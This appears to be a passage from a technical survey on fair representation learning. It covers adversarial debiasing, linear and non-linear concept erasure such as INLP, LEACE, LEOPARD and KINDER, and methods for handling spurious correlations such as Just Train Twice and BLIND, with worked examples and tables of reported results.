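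### FairTFM: hiding whichever column the user names

Adversarial debiasing normally requires a new training run for each task and each attribute. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) introduces FairTFM, a tabular foundation model that avoids this. A tabular foundation model trains on many tables in advance. A user then gives it some labelled rows from a new table, and it predicts the labels of other rows without further training. A bank, for example, could mark gender as the sensitive column in its labelled rows and get predictions for new applicants without supplying their gender.

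The researchers trained FairTFM on 300,000 synthetic tables. In each table, they randomly chose one column as the protected attribute, removed it from the ordinary features, and trained an adversary to predict it through a gradient reversal layer.

The researchers then tested how well a probe could recover gender, race and age from the representations, using a task of predicting high incomes in Alabama. The probe's average AUROC across the three attributes was 0.746 for a version of the network trained without the fairness components and 0.542 for FairTFM with a loss weight of 25, the strongest setting. The paper calls the probe linear, but the researchers used XGBoost, which builds non-linear decision trees, so this is a harder test than a linear probe. One of the attributes could still be fairly easy to recover despite the low average.

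The AUROC for the label fell from 0.823 without the adversary to 0.805 at a loss weight of 0.7. That small loss belongs to a much weaker setting than the 0.542, so the two figures do not show that FairTFM can hide an attribute almost completely at little cost. The results on 120 tasks from US census surveys give a better idea of the cost:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in equalized odds |
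|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5 (no fairness training) | 77.0% | 12.1 points | 14.5 points |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 10.7 points | 13.4 points |
| FairTFM, weight 0.7 | 72.9% | 7.7 points | 9.8 points |
| FairTFM, weight 10 | 71.1% | 6.3 points | 7.6 points |
| FairTFM, weight 25 | 68.8% | 5.9 points | 7.2 points |

Most of the improvement comes at the lowest weight. Raising the weight from 0.7 to 25 lowers accuracy by another 4.1 points and narrows the gap in positive predictions by only 1.8 points. The comparison with TabPFNv2.5 doesn't isolate the effect of the adversary, because FairTFM also uses a small, simple network. On ten of the tasks, the researchers compared FairTFM with the same network trained without the fairness components. At a weight of 0.7, the two had very similar accuracy, and FairTFM had smaller gaps.

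Kenfack and colleagues define a fair representation as one that is independent of the attribute among people with the same label, which is class-conditional invariance. But their adversary never receives the label, so the training objective encourages marginal invariance, which does not condition on the label. A developer who needs equalized odds should check that a method's training objective matches its stated definition of fairness before adopting it.

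### A fresh classifier can recover the attribute

Elazar and Goldberg showed that a network can retain information about an attribute even when the adversary does no better than chance at predicting it. They trained networks on tweets to do one of two simple tasks: predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, or whether it mentioned another user. The adversary had to predict the author's race, gender or age. The two groups for each attribute were equally common in the data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

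In the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy for race dropped to 49.0%. The researchers then stopped training the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its representations. The attacker had the same design as the adversary and used the same data, but it identified race 56.0% of the time. The other combinations gave similar results:

| Task and hidden attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary | Attacker's accuracy, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
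|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over guessing in the first row, but only about a sixth of it for gender.

The adversary can fail even when the representation still reveals group membership, because the encoder keeps changing during training. Suppose the adversary has learned that a high value of some number in the representation indicates group A. If the encoder flips the number's sign, the adversary's guesses become wrong, but the number still reveals just as much about the group. An attacker trained after the encoder has stopped changing can learn the new pattern. The developer needs to know whether any classifier could recover the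 attribute, but a low adversary score shows only that one classifier failed at one point in training.

Elazar and Goldberg looked for more specific causes. Attackers could recover the attributes even from the encoder's training examples, with 58% to 64% accuracy, so the encoder had not simply memorised how to clean those examples. Rare words may be partly responsible. When attackers consistently identified the race of a tweet's author, the tweet tended to contain rarer words than tweets on which they disagreed, and the encoder may have had too few examples of such words to learn to hide what they reveal.

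A follow-up study by Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), casts doubt on half of these results. They tested the gender and age attackers on text from other sources, such as hotel reviews, blogs and new collections of tweets. Accuracy was mostly within three points of 50%, except for age in blogs, where it was 55%. The attackers had apparently learned patterns peculiar to the original sample, which came from only 436 Twitter users. However, attackers trained on the network without an adversary did little better on the new text. There was not much general information about gender or age to remove, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether adversarial training can remove it.

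The team did not retest race, where the evidence is stronger. Elazar and Goldberg's attacker did better on 166,000 unseen tweets (59.7%) than on the original tweets. But race was unusually hard to hide in this data because the race labels were partly inferred from the words in the tweets.

Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) encountered the same problem in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*. They trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity while hiding each sample's sex, tissue, sequencing equipment and source dataset. A logistic regression trained afterwards could still recover considerable information about these attributes, though usually less as the researchers increased the loss weight. They suggest two reasons: the adversary may have been too limited, and some attributes may correlate with age, in which case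 hiding them fully conflicts with predicting age well.

### Stronger adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by making it larger, raising its loss weight, and using several adversaries at once, each starting from different random weights. Each method helped in some cases, but none removed all the information, and combining them did not help further.

Enlarging the adversary had unpredictable effects. An adversary with 8,000 hidden units worked better for gender than the standard one with 300, and 500 units worked best for age, but no larger adversary improved on the standard one for race. Using five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy for race from 56.0% to 54.8%, while sentiment accuracy fell slightly, from 64.7% to 63.8%. With ten adversaries, the network could not learn the main task.

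Hiding a protected attribute is usually harder in real data, because the attribute correlates with the label. When the researchers created such a correlation between race and sentiment, the attacker's accuracy was 73.5% without an adversary and 60.6% with one. With larger adversaries, it rose to between 64% and 69%. Using five adversaries lowered it to 58.6%, but sentiment accuracy fell to 71.5%, from 79.5% with no adversary.

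### Guarantees for fair representations

Another reply is to accept that some information will remain and put a limit on the harm it can do. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, propose a method called FRG. The developer chooses the largest acceptable gap in positive predictions, ε, and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, δ. FRG then works in three stages:

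1. It trains an encoder on most of the training data (90% in the experiments), aiming for one that will pass the final test.
2. It trains a separate adversary to guess the protected attribute from the finished encoder's representations.
3. It applies this adversary to the remaining data and computes an upper confidence limit on the gap between the groups in its guesses. If the limit is at most ε, FRG releases the encoder. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

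The test covers classifiers that nobody has trained yet because, as Feldman and colleagues had noted, any rule with a large approval gap can also be used to guess people's group. For two groups and a yes-or-no prediction Ŷ, the gap equals |Cov(Ŷ, S)| / Var(S), where S is the protected attribute. For the postcode lender, this is 0.15 / 0.25, the 60-point gap. The classifier that best guesses S therefore has the largest possible gap.

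Luo and colleagues compared FRG with six other methods on three datasets, training each method 20 times with δ set at 10%. FRG found a solution and stayed within the chosen gap, both at least 90% of the time. Several other methods, including that of Madras and colleagues, met the limit on the tuning data but often exceeded it on new data. FARE also stayed within the limits, but the gaps it could certify were often several times larger than the one requested. Twenty runs are too few to confirm a failure rate of 10% or less, since a method with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 14%.

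The guarantee also assumes that the adversary in the second stage is the best possible one, which Elazar and Goldberg's results give reason to doubt. FRG's adversary is more reliable than an ordinary one because it trains against a finished encoder and uses data that the encoder has not used. But if a better adversary exists, the true gap could exceed ε. The guarantee covers only people drawn from the same population as the data. FRG's encoder also takes the protected attribute as an input, so a lender would need to know the race or sex of every new applicant.

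### Choosing the settings and deciding when to stop

A reasonable starting point is an adversary about as large as the probe used later to check the result. The adversary also has to adapt as the encoder changes. In each training step, Paul and colleagues updated the adversary five times and then updated the encoder against it twice. They also ignored the first 50 rounds when choosing the final model, because training is unstable early on.

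The loss weight has no standard scale. A weight of 5 reduced Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment classifier to guessing, while Kenfack and colleagues used weights up to 25 and Paul and colleagues up to 50. A developer therefore has to try several values and record both task accuracy and leakage for each. Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague (2026), in *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, avoid some of this work by adjusting the weight during training. After each pass through the data, their program compares the groups' rates of positive predictions and raises the weight if their ratio is below target. This moves the predictions towards demographic parity, but a developer still has to check the representation for leakage.

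To decide when to stop training, the developer should freeze the encoder of each candidate version of the network, train new linear and non-linear probes on its output, and test them on people whose data was not used to train the encoder or the probes. Barrett and colleagues' results are a reason to test on people from another source as well. The developer should never use the adversary's own score to decide when to stop, nor task accuracy alone, since the most accurate version may also leak the attribute. If the goal is class-conditional invariance, the developer should run the probes separately for each true label. Otherwise a probe can predict the group from label information alone, and the developer might reject a representation that meets the goal.

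Probes rarely score exactly 50%, so the developer needs to choose a tolerance in advance. Paul and colleagues estimated the chance level by shuffling the attribute labels and training the same probe again. A developer who tests many versions will find one that passes by luck, which is why FRG does not try again after a failed test. The developer therefore needs to run the final check on data from people whose data was not used to choose between versions.

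## Erasing an attribute from a trained model

Adversarial training requires access to the whole network, which developers who build on a foundation model often lack. They can instead use concept erasure, which edits each representation with a fixed formula before the last layer computes a prediction. A developer normally needs to know the attribute for a sample of people to find the formula, but doesn't need it to run the finished classifier.

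### Removing the difference between the averages

Suppose a lender's network represents each applicant with two numbers, G + H and H, where G is +1 for group A and −1 for group B, and H is +1 for a good payment history and −1 for a bad one. The groups are the same size and half of each has a good history, so there are four equally common kinds of applicant. The table gives their representations before and after three possible edits.

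| Applicant | Original | Mean-difference projection | One round of INLP | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good history | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
| A, bad history | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, −1) |
| B, good history | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| B, bad history | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, −1) |
| Average squared change | | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The simplest edit, mean-difference projection, starts from the average representation of each group, which is (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B. The difference between them is δ = (2, 0). The lender removes the part of each representation that lies in this direction:

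x − δ × [δ · (x − m)] / (δ · δ),

where m is the average over everyone, here (0, 0), and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. This sets the first number to zero for every applicant. Members of A and B with the same history now have identical representations, so no classifier can tell the groups apart.

The edit also deletes the information about payment history in the first number. That does no harm here, because the second number contains the same information. But if the representation were a single number, the edit would give every applicant the same value.

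### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, used classifiers to find the directions to remove. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the representations.
2. Remove the part of each representation that the classifier uses, by projecting onto the directions to which it gives no weight (its nullspace).
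3. Train a new classifier on the edited representations, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

In the lender's example, the classifier that separates the groups most widely subtracts the second number from the first, which gives G exactly. After the lender removes that direction, the groups' averages still differ, and a new classifier can correctly identify the group for three in four applicants. A second round removes the only remaining direction, which also removes the payment history. INLP can take several rounds to do what one mean-difference projection does, because the best direction for telling the groups apart is not the direction in which their averages differ.

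Real representations have hundreds of numbers, so losing a few directions matters less. Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers. A linear classifier could initially tell male-associated words from female-associated ones perfectly, but after 35 rounds of INLP its accuracy was 49.3%. They also compared ten rounds of INLP with removing ten directions that people had chosen, such as the difference between "he" and "she". Accuracy fell to 54.4% with INLP but only to 80.7% with the hand-picked directions, which had missed much of the gender information.

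*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single mean-difference projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP's 35 rounds did, and disturbed the other relationships between words less.

Much of the evidence on erasure comes from Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short online biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019. Each biography is labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions, and a classifier has to predict the profession. Researchers usually measure fairness by the gap in true positive rates between women and men, for example how much more often the classifier recognises female nurses than male nurses. They summarise the 28 gaps with their root mean square, called the typical gap below.

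Ravfogel and colleagues removed 300 directions from the biographies' representations in BERT, an older language model. The typical gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. When they removed directions from word-count representations of the biographies instead, the gap fell from 0.203 to 0.124 and accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.1%.

They also used Elazar and Goldberg's dataset of tweets, whose race labels distinguish African-American English from Standard American English. When both dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, INLP reduced the gap from 0.19 to 0.16 and lowered accuracy by one point. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, the gap fell from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. As with adversarial training, accuracy falls much more when the attribute helps to predict the label.

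### LEACE, the smallest linear edit

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that a linear edit leaves no linear classifier able to predict the attribute better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average representation after the edit. When no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, the representation has linear guardedness. The result holds for every convex loss, meaning a penalty for which the loss at the average of several predictions is never more than the average of their losses. The usual losses for training linear classifiers are convex.

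The proof that equal averages are enough is short. Because the loss L is convex, a linear classifier with weights W and constant b satisfies

average of L(b + Wx, z) within group z ≥ L(b + W × (average x in group z), z).

If the groups have the same average x, the right-hand side is the loss from giving everyone the same prediction, so the classifier cannot do better than that. Conversely, if the averages differ, a classifier that starts from the best constant prediction can reduce its loss by giving a little weight to the direction of the difference.

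Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the representations least. For two groups, its formula simplifies to

x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the representation vary together. Like mean-difference projection, LEACE moves each representation along δ, but it calculates the distance differently. The term δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m) is the best linear guess of a person's group, up to a scale factor, and LEACE moves the person in proportion to that guess. In the lender's example the guess equals G, so LEACE subtracts G from the first number and leaves (H, H). Mean-difference projection deleted G + H, which is why its average squared change was twice as large.

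LEACE makes the smallest linear edit that leaves every number in the representation uncorrelated with group. After a linear edit, a number is uncorrelated with group exactly when it is uncorrelated with the best linear guess of group. LEACE therefore regresses each number on that guess and subtracts the part the regression predicts, which is the smallest change that removes the correlation. Because this is the smallest change for each number separately, LEACE remains the best linear edit even if some numbers matter more than others.

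On Bias in Bios, Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's representations. The profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier to the edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap went back up to 0.158. Refitting undid about two thirds of the improvement, even though no linear classifier could predict gender from the edited representations. A developer who retrains the last layer after an edit should measure the gap again.

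LEACE can also edit a network's internal layers. Belrose and colleagues edit the layers in order, fitting each edit after making the earlier ones, because a change to one layer affects all later layers. They tested this by removing information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from language models, so it is less clear how well it works for narrower concepts.

### What a linear edit leaves behind

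As with residualisation, a non-linear classifier may still recover the attribute after a linear edit, because two groups can have equal averages but different distributions. Suppose that, after an edit, half of group A has the value −2 and half has 2, while half of group B has −1 and half has 1. Both averages are zero, but squaring the values gives 4 for everyone in A and 1 for everyone in B.

A linear last layer can treat these groups differently too. It gives them the same average score because their averages are equal, but their approval rates can still differ. If a lender approves everyone with a value above 1.5, it approves half of A and nobody in B.

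*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that rankings can also reveal the attribute, even when the groups' average scores are equal. Suppose a third of group A scores 2 and the rest score −1, while everyone in B scores 0. Both groups average 0, but a random member of B outscores a random member of A two times in three, an AUROC of 0.67. The paper also distinguishes erasure across a whole dataset from erasure within each category of the task, because gender can be hidden overall but still detectable among nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues had tried to prevent this by training each round's classifier on one randomly chosen profession or sentiment, which pushes the representation towards hiding the attribute within each class.

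The non-linear traces are large in practice. After INLP was applied to the word vectors, linear classifiers could only guess gender, but a small neural network still recovered it with 85.0% accuracy. LEACE leaves even more in BERT's representations of the biographies, where a neural network recovers gender with 98.6% accuracy. This is expected because, with two groups, LEACE removes only one of 768 directions.

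Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general method can remove an attribute completely without damaging the representation, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and nobody could find it without the key.

### Non-linear erasure

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) presents LEOPARD, which tries to match the groups' whole distributions. It keeps a chosen number of directions and discards the rest, learning which to keep by minimising the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups. LEOPARD struggled to remove strong linear differences, so it worked better when the researchers applied LEACE first. They then trained new non-linear probes on the resulting representations. The table also includes KRaM, a 2023 method that edits representations with a neural network.

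| Edit | Gender probe | Profession accuracy | Race probe | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% | 88.0% | 75.8% |
| LEACE | 98.6% | 79.8% | 84.5% | 75.7% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| LEACE then LEOPARD, moderate | 59.7% | 70.1% | 73.3% | 73.5% |
| LEACE then LEOPARD, strong | 54.1% | 54.1% | 57.2% | 70.2% |

Guessing would be right 53.5% of the time for gender and 50% for race. The moderate version of LEOPARD keeps 250 of 768 directions for the biographies and 75 of 300 for the tweets, and the strong version keeps 50 and 15. On the biographies, the moderate version is a much better compromise than KRaM, which removes slightly more gender information but lowers accuracy by another 19 points. The moderate version also reduced the typical gap between men and women from 0.156 to 0.106. On the tweets, KRaM is better at both hiding race and predicting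 sentiment. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to LEOPARD's reliance on discarding directions, which does more damage when the network encodes the attribute non-linearly.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. The first network turns the original representation into an edited one. The second reconstructs the original from the edited version and the person's gender. Because the second network receives gender separately, the first has no need to preserve it. Training minimises

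reconstruction error + λ × (dependence between the edited representation and gender),

where λ sets the strength of the erasure. The measure of dependence is zero only when the two are completely independent.

With BERT's representations, this method kept profession accuracy at about 74% while a probe's accuracy for gender was about 56%. At a similar level of erasure, LEOPARD's profession accuracy was 65.5%. Simai and colleagues also compared their method with Obliviator, from *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026). Obliviator can use the task labels to decide what to preserve, while the new method does not use them. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator's profession accuracy was about 61% with the profession labels and 56% without them. The new method's advantage also held for representations from three other language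 models. On the dialect tweets, it did better than Obliviator when Obliviator had no task labels. With the labels, Obliviator matched it at predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user, but did worse at predicting sentiment when little information about race remained.

Simai and colleagues prove that erasure is complete, and preserves everything else, if reconstruction is perfect and the edited representation is independent of the attribute. Training may not meet these conditions. The proof also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute, which is false for these biographies because some professions have many more women than others. When the researchers gradually broke this assumption in a simulation, a probe still did no better than chance at predicting the attribute, but the method lost more and more of the information that overlapped with it.

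*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) again uses the difference between averages, but first converts each representation into a longer list of non-linear features, each the cosine of a random combination of the original numbers. It then projects out the differences between the groups' averages in the new list. This can remove differences that a linear edit misses. In the example with values of ±2 and ±1, both groups average zero, but the average cosine is −0.42 in A and 0.54 in B.

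Mogharabin and colleagues measured gaps in true positive rates on the biographies and the dialect tweets, which the table shows in percentage points. The largest gap is for the profession or sentiment where the true positive rates differ most.

| Edit | Profession accuracy | Typical gap | Largest gap | Sentiment accuracy | Typical gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 16.2 | 47.3 | 80.1% | 17.5 | 25.6 |
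| INLP | 80.7% | 14.9 | 45.5 | 79.8% | 17.9 | 25.3 |
| LEACE | 80.7% | 14.5 | 45.2 | 79.9% | 18.6 | 26.3 |
| KINDER | 81.9% | 15.2 | 41.5 | 79.2% | 14.1 | 16.7 |

KINDER clearly does best on the tweets. On the biographies it is the most accurate, and its largest gap is smaller than any other method's, but INLP and LEACE both have a smaller typical gap. INLP's gap is much larger here than in Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment, where INLP cut the gap by about half but lowered accuracy by nearly six points. One likely reason is that Mogharabin and colleagues chose each method's settings for performance on the main task, which favours weak erasure. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method is fairest when a developer is willing to give up some accuracy.

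KINDER's guarantee covers only the averages it equalises. It amounts to full independence only if those averages determine the whole distribution.

### SHIFT: switching off features by hand

All these methods need someone to name the attribute and label it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, introduced SHIFT, in which a person looks inside the model and decides what it should ignore. It relies on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal numbers as a longer list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and a person can often tell what each one responds to, such as female pronouns or medical terms. SHIFT works as follows:

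1. Rank the features by how much they affect the classifier's predictions.
2. Inspect the highest-ranked features, including examples of text that activates them.
3. Switch off those that are irrelevant to the task.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier with those features switched off.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on biographies of nurses and professors from Bias in Bios. In their training data, gender predicted profession perfectly, so a classifier could succeed by learning either gender or profession. On test data where the two were unrelated, the original classifier was right only 63% of the time. Switching off 55 features raised this to 88.5%, and then retraining raised it to 93%. A classifier trained on balanced data also reached 93%.

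Other researchers have objected that this test is too easy. Ten of the 55 features are in the model's first layer, which converts individual words into numbers before later layers combine them. Switching off only those ten gives an accuracy of 85.6%, close to the result for all 55. Switching off only the other 45 gives 84%, but accuracy for the worst combination of gender and profession drops from 76% to 58.5%.

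The task also does not require knowing the model's internal features. The critics deleted pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the biographies and trained an ordinary classifier on the remaining text. It reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% for the worst combination. Their classifier used an earlier layer of the model than the original experiment did. With the original layer, accuracy was 86.5%.

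SHIFT may work where deleting words does not, but this experiment is poor evidence for that, because SHIFT's success here may come mainly from ignoring the same words. One clear advantage of SHIFT is that a person inspecting the features might discover a shortcut nobody had suspected, whereas deleting words works only if the developer already knows which words to delete.

### Erasing an attribute without labels

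A developer who knows which attributes matter may still have no record of them. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, used people's self-descriptions instead. They trained classifiers to predict whether answers on four Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites were helpful. Many users write a short profile, which may mention a home town, a university or a job.

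The method, H-SAL, converts each answer and its author's profile into lists of numbers, called representations. It finds the 50 directions in the answers' representations that vary most closely with the profiles, and removes them. The developer needs profiles to find these directions, but not to classify new answers. H-SAL adapts a method called SAL, which uses attribute labels instead of profiles. With two groups, SAL amounts to a mean-difference projection, which removes the direction between the groups' averages.

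Shao and colleagues measured gaps in true positive rates for five attributes: country, gender, display name, reputation on the site and level of engagement. They inferred gender from display names, so those labels are uncertain. The table gives some of the gaps in percentage points, averaged over three language models. The researchers also removed 50 random directions as a control.

| Site and attribute | No erasure | Random directions | SAL, with labels | H-SAL, with profiles |
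|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackOverflow, country | 11.5 | 10.8 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Mathematics, reputation | 11.8 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| SuperUser, display name | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| StackOverflow, gender | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| English, country | 10.1 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| English, engagement | 9.6 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 6.5 |

H-SAL left a smaller gap than SAL in 13 of the 20 combinations of site and attribute, an equal gap in two and a larger one in five. This is a surprisingly good result for a method without labels, but the comparison is not quite even because H-SAL always removed 50 directions, while SAL removed only as many as each attribute's labels required. H-SAL also reduced accuracy in every combination, by between 0.7 and 3.9 points, and usually by more than SAL did.

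H-SAL widened the gender gap on StackOverflow, which was almost zero to begin with. It barely helped with gender or country on the English site, where removing random directions did slightly better for country. For engagement on that site, labels worked much better than profiles. The method depends on profiles containing the same information about an attribute as the answers do. Shao and colleagues suggest that clues to location are weaker in the English site's profiles, or harder to separate from the content of the answers.

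The gender results are also hard to interpret because the classifiers could hardly predict helpfulness in that part of the data. Before erasure, their accuracy was between 54% and 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Shao and colleagues still needed labels to measure these gaps, so a developer who uses H-SAL should try to get labels for a small test sample.

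## Ignoring easy features that nobody has labelled

Most of the corrections so far need someone to name the attribute that a classifier should ignore, but often nobody knows which one it is. The standard example is Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. A classifier can do well by using the background, and a developer who hasn't labelled the backgrounds will only see that average accuracy is high. The problem appears in the worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and easy feature the classifier handles worst, such as waterbirds on land.

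### Why networks learn the easy feature first

Neural networks tend to learn simple features before complex ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) separated birds in images from their backgrounds and recorded a network's response to each during training. The response to the backgrounds settled much sooner.

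They explain this with a model that has two features. The core feature, such as the bird, has strength c and always agrees with the label. The easy feature, such as the background, has strength s and agrees with the label with probability p. Strength is how quickly the network would learn a feature if every example supported it. At the start of training the network has no preference, so every example has an equal pull. All of them pull the core feature in the right direction, and the network learns it at a rate of c/2. For the easy feature, a share p of the examples pulls one way and the rest pull the other way, which gives a rate of s(2p − 1)/2. The easy feature therefore dominates when

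s(2p − 1) > c.

Suppose s = 2, c = 1 and p = 0.95. The left side is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, which is above 1. Where the two features agree, the network's score for the correct label rises at a rate of (1 + 1.8)/2 = 1.4. Where they disagree, it changes at a rate of (1 − 1.8)/2 = −0.4, so the network becomes worse than guessing on waterbirds on land while it improves on most other photographs. Dominance ends at p = 0.75, where 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the share of exceptions would have to rise from 5% to 25%. Collecting more photographs in the same proportions would not help, because p would stay the same.

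This condition covers only the start of training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed a small non-linear network for longer. In their task, the label depends on whether two inputs differ, and a third input nearly always agrees with the label. They proved that the network ends up following the third input on almost every example, including the exceptions, where this gives the wrong answer. This happens even with enough data to learn the real rule if the third input were uninformative. The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. If that share stays fixed, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the real rule too, but retains the shortcut.

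Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, examined linear networks that had finished training. In their simplest case, the data form separate clusters, and the network gives the direction of each cluster a weight of

πm / (v + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero and v is the average variance within clusters. With m = 1 and v = 0.25, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.64, and one with 5% gets 0.17. If v were zero, both would get a weight of 1. Common patterns therefore keep more influence even after training, as long as examples vary within each cluster, which real images always do.

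### Giving more weight to a biased network's mistakes

If a network learns the easy feature first, its early mistakes are probably on examples where that feature predicts the wrong label. Two well-known methods use these mistakes in place of group labels.

Learning from Failure, which Nam and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a biased network and a main network side by side:

1. The biased network trains with a loss that favours examples it already gets right, which strengthens its reliance on the shortcut.
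2. Each example gets a weight equal to the biased network's loss divided by the sum of both networks' losses.
3. The main network trains with these weights.

If a waterbird on land has a loss of 3 in the biased network and 1 in the main one, its weight is 0.75. A waterbird on water with losses of 0.1 and 1 has a weight of 0.09.

Just Train Twice, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, is simpler:

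1. Train an ordinary classifier for a few rounds.
2. List the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Train a new classifier, counting the listed examples several times.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs are exceptions and the early classifier gets exactly those wrong. Counting each of them 19 times gives them the same total weight as the other 950, so p falls from 0.95 to 0.5 and the background no longer helps predict the label. In the two-feature example, counting them about 6.3 times would be enough to reach p = 0.75. But if the early classifier trains for too long, it memorises the exceptions, leaving no errors to upweight.

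Fazla and Hashemi use a biased network to choose training data. After each round, they weight each example by exp(−loss / median loss), which gives more weight to examples with a low loss. They then train another network, adding the logarithm of the biased network's probabilities to the new network's scores. If the background alone makes "landbird" 95% likely, the new network starts with odds of 19 to 1 for that answer. It has little left to learn from landbirds on that background, but to classify a waterbird there correctly, it must use features of the bird itself to overcome those odds.

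They used the two networks' losses to select 10% of the training data, starting with examples that were hard for the biased network, and trained an ordinary classifier on the selection. Compared with ordinary training on all the data, worst-group accuracy rose from 81% to 92% on Waterbirds, from 57% to 83% on coloured digits, from 73% to 79% on MetaShift and from 66% to 84% on photographs of cars. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98% to 93%. Using group labels to choose a balanced 10% worked about as well on Waterbirds (93%) and the cars (84%), but worse on the other two.

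### BLIND and the feature sieve

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, look for examples on which a classifier's success is easy to predict. While the main classifier trains, a small "success detector" receives its representation of each example, but not the correct label, and predicts whether the main classifier will be right. If the detector can tell, the main classifier is probably relying on something simple. The example's loss is then multiplied by

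(1 − q)^γ,

where q is the probability that the detector gave to what actually happened, and γ sets the strength of the correction. With γ = 2, an example gets a weight of 0.25 if q is 0.5 and only 0.01 if q is 0.9. BLIND also reduces the weight of predictable failures.

BLIND's results in 2022 were modest. On the tweets in two dialects of English, it reduced the typical gap in true positive rates from 0.267 to 0.240 with the language model BERT. The same weighting scheme with a detector trained on race labels reduced the gap to 0.124. On the Bias in Bios biographies, BLIND left the gender gap unchanged with BERT and reduced it from 0.134 to 0.123 with another model, DeBERTa, while accuracy fell by three to four points.

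The feature sieve, which Tiwari and Shenoy developed at Google in 2023, changes the network's early layers, where simple features such as colour and texture tend to be available. Complex features need more layers. The method attaches a small extra classifier to an early layer and alternates between training it to predict the label from that layer and changing the early layers until it gives every label the same probability. The rest of the network continues to train on the task, so it has to use features that the early layers could not compute. This resembles adversarial training, but it hides easy information about the label instead of information about a protected attribute.

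### Using other attributes in place of the missing one

Sometimes a dataset lacks the protected attribute but has labels for many others. Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, use such labels as substitutes for gender and age in photographs of faces. To train a classifier that detects neckties, for example, their method works as follows:

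1. Train an ordinary classifier and measure how much its accuracy varies with each of the other labelled attributes.
2. Choose the attribute with the largest variation. Optionally, choose another with a large variation that is statistically independent of it.
3. Divide the images by every combination of necktie and chosen attributes, which makes four groups with one attribute and eight with two. Train the network to bring representations together within each group and push the groups apart.
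4. Train a necktie classifier on the new representations.

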